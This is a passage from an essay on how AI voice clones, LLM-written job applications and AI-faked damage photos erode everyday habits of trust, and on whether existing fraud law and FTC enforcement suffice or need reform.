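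Many offenders are also abroad. Cross-border fraud made up more than 10% of reports in 2023, with a median loss somewhere between $141 and $511. That is too little to justify hiring a lawyer to sue in a foreign court, so Dickinson recommends that the FTC concentrate on foreign swindlers and leave more domestic ones to private lawsuits. A 2006 law lets the agency exchange confidential evidence with foreign police and regulators, which private lawyers can't do.

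### A familiar voice

People protect themselves from deception mostly by habit, and some of those habits rely on by-products of technology. Pedestrians used to listen for engines before crossing the road, though nobody had designed engines to warn them. When quiet electric cars made listening unreliable, regulators preserved the habit by requiring the cars to make an artificial noise (McKenna and Hartzog, 2026, *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*, drawing on Calo's work).

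The habit of recognising relatives by their voices on the telephone worked because very few people could convincingly imitate someone they had never met. *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that listeners who compared a real voice with an AI copy of it judged the two to be the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was artificial, listeners correctly identified AI voices only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

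Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *Voice Clones Sound Realistic but Not (Yet) Hyperrealistic*. Listeners judged 58% of the cloned voices and 62% of the real ones to be human. They doubted more than a third of the real voices, so they weren't simply gullible.

These listeners heard short recordings of strangers, and a mother knows her son's voice much better. But the listeners knew that some voices might be fake, whereas the mother has just heard that her son is in jail. The caller can also blame a bad line or start crying. Hanging up and ringing the son's usual number is safer than listening more carefully, because the caller would then need to control the son's phone as well as copy his voice.

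### A carefully written letter

Employers used to learn something about applicants from a cover letter tailored to the job, even if they didn't care about writing skill. Such a letter took time to write, and able, interested applicants were more likely to make the effort.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short-term jobs. They measured how closely each application fitted the job advertisement. Before LLMs became available, employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who had tailored their applications, but afterwards they were not.

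Galdin and Silbert used a model of the market to simulate hiring if written applications gave employers no information about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The model covers only one website, and employers elsewhere can hold interviews or set tests. The fall in what employers would pay for a tailored application is firmer evidence, because it comes from their actual choices.

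Hardly any of these applicants were trying to deceive employers. Someone who asks an LLM to improve an honest letter hasn't deceived anybody, but the employer can no longer tell that letter from one that took no effort. Consumers who rely on careful writing to judge whether an email really comes from their bank lose a clue in the same way.

### A photograph of mouldy fruit

Online shops have long accepted photographs as proof that goods arrived damaged. Some large Chinese shopping platforms then refund the buyer without asking for the goods back, since returning a box of fruit, for example, would cost more than the fruit is worth. The policy is convenient for honest buyers, but it depends on photographs of damage being hard to fake.

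Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, interviewed 29 people who had dealt with refund fraud as merchants, platform workers or both. The interviewees described photographs with AI-generated mould on durians, cracks in shoes and a break in a phone case. One merchant found that somebody had used the same altered photograph to claim refunds from four shops.

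Here the victims are sellers, who have little reason to dispute false refund claims. One platform worker said that refunds of up to 20 yuan (about $3) generally went through automatically. A fruit seller reported making about one yuan per order. On a 20-yuan order, a false refund would lose that seller the 19 yuan spent on fruit and delivery, equal to the profit from 19 honest orders. But ten minutes spent disputing the claim could cost more in wages than the seller would recover. Several merchants also said that a bad review would hurt them more than paying the refund.

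The interviews can't show how common the fraud is, because Zhang and colleagues chose people who had experienced it. The fraud also predates AI. Merchants described buyers who tore clothes or broke mirrors before photographing them. Those buyers had to destroy something, whereas a buyer who uses AI to add a crack to a photo of shoes still has an undamaged pair.

Some merchants now ask for a video or for photographs from several angles, and find that cheats usually can't fake these. This will protect them only until AI video gets good enough. Offering to exchange the goods may work for longer, because it tests what the buyer wants and doesn't rely on pictures. According to one merchant, cheats refuse to return anything and ask only for money. But honest buyers would still have the nuisance of sending fruit back, which the policy was meant to spare them.

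### The case for leaving the law alone

In the United States, a seller who lies to consumers through a chatbot already breaks the FTC Act, state consumer statutes and the common law of fraud, as would a seller who lied by any other means. Dickinson therefore argues that cheap deception calls for more enforcement rather than new prohibitions. In his view, digital tools make deception cheaper but have no special power to deceive, and swindlers would ignore a law against the tools just as they ignore the Do Not Call Registry.

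General rules also adapt better than specific ones. American drug law used to list banned substances one by one, so chemists altered a molecule slightly and sold the result. In 1986 Congress extended the law to substances that closely resembled the listed ones. People can evade a law against one deceptive technique in the same way, but a general ban on deception also covers techniques not yet invented.

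Rules aimed at a technology can also harm honest businesses. Dickinson's best example is the DETOUR Act, a bill in Congress meant to stop large online companies from manipulating users. It would have required a company to get each user's consent before dividing users into groups to compare designs, set up an independent review board, and remind users of the tests every 90 days. Although swindlers use such tests to find the most deceptive page, Google uses them to check whether people can understand a new feature in Gmail.

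Dickinson doesn't oppose every specific rule. He thinks a rule on subscriptions that renew unless the customer cancels would do little harm, because that technique has few good uses. This reasoning is close to Surden's test of least constraint.

Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) extends the argument to technology law in general. He says that lawmakers can't predict how a technology will develop, and that large companies have the most influence over the resulting rules. Those companies can also afford to comply. After Mississippi required social media sites to verify users' ages, the small network Bluesky withdrew from the state, and Mastodon said it didn't have the means to comply. "Fraud is still fraud," Dickinson writes, and he would rather let judges apply old principles to new facts.

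### Adequate on paper

This is a strong argument against banning general-purpose tools, but a much weaker defence of the existing system. Dickinson's earlier article shows how small losses, changing screens, arbitration clauses and foreign addresses keep victims out of court. He would like legislatures to add minimum damages or lawyers' fees, and thinks Congress may also need to limit arbitration clauses. He proposes that the FTC redirect its efforts only because he doesn't expect those changes to happen.

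A few dozen cases a year can't make up for the missing lawsuits if the number of frauds keeps growing. Brennen and colleagues write that general consumer statutes probably reach many harms from AI, but that these statutes mostly work after the harm has occurred and don't require companies to check their systems beforehand.

McKenna and Hartzog distinguish between activities that cause more of the same harm as they grow and activities that start to cause a different harm. Class actions suit the first kind of activity because they add up many similar losses. They don't have to take account of people outside the case. Most of the fraud in the gadget example is of the first kind, since each customer loses $40 no matter how many others do.

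Damage to trust is the second kind of harm, because it affects people no swindler has contacted. An applicant who spends an evening on a cover letter no longer gains the advantage that effort used to bring. A man calling his mother from a borrowed phone has to prove who he is. Refunding every fraud victim in full would not compensate these people.

McKenna and Hartzog conclude that lawmakers should act early, before a harmful technology becomes too established to restrict. This may be right for facial recognition, their main example, but Dickinson's objection applies to tools that generate text and speech, because their honest uses are so common. Lawmakers could instead leave the tools alone and make lies easier to prove, by requiring large sellers to keep a copy of what they told each customer, as a bank keeps a record of each payment. That would cost an honest seller little beyond storage,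 though the copies would need protection because they would contain personal information.

Willis proposes a change that judges could make without new legislation. If a company's customers bought something because they believed an important falsehood, the court would presume that the company had caused the belief. The company could present evidence that the belief came from somewhere else. In the gadget case, lawyers could survey customers about what they thought they were buying instead of reconstructing 100,000 conversations. Companies would also have a reason to program their sales systems to leave customers with accurate beliefs.

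The risk is that honest sellers would be blamed when customers didn't read the description or forgot it. Comparing sellers with similar ones would reduce that risk. If 15% of customers misunderstand what a gadget does wherever they buy it, a seller with a rate of 15% has probably done nothing wrong, but one with a rate of 70% should have to explain why its rate is so high.
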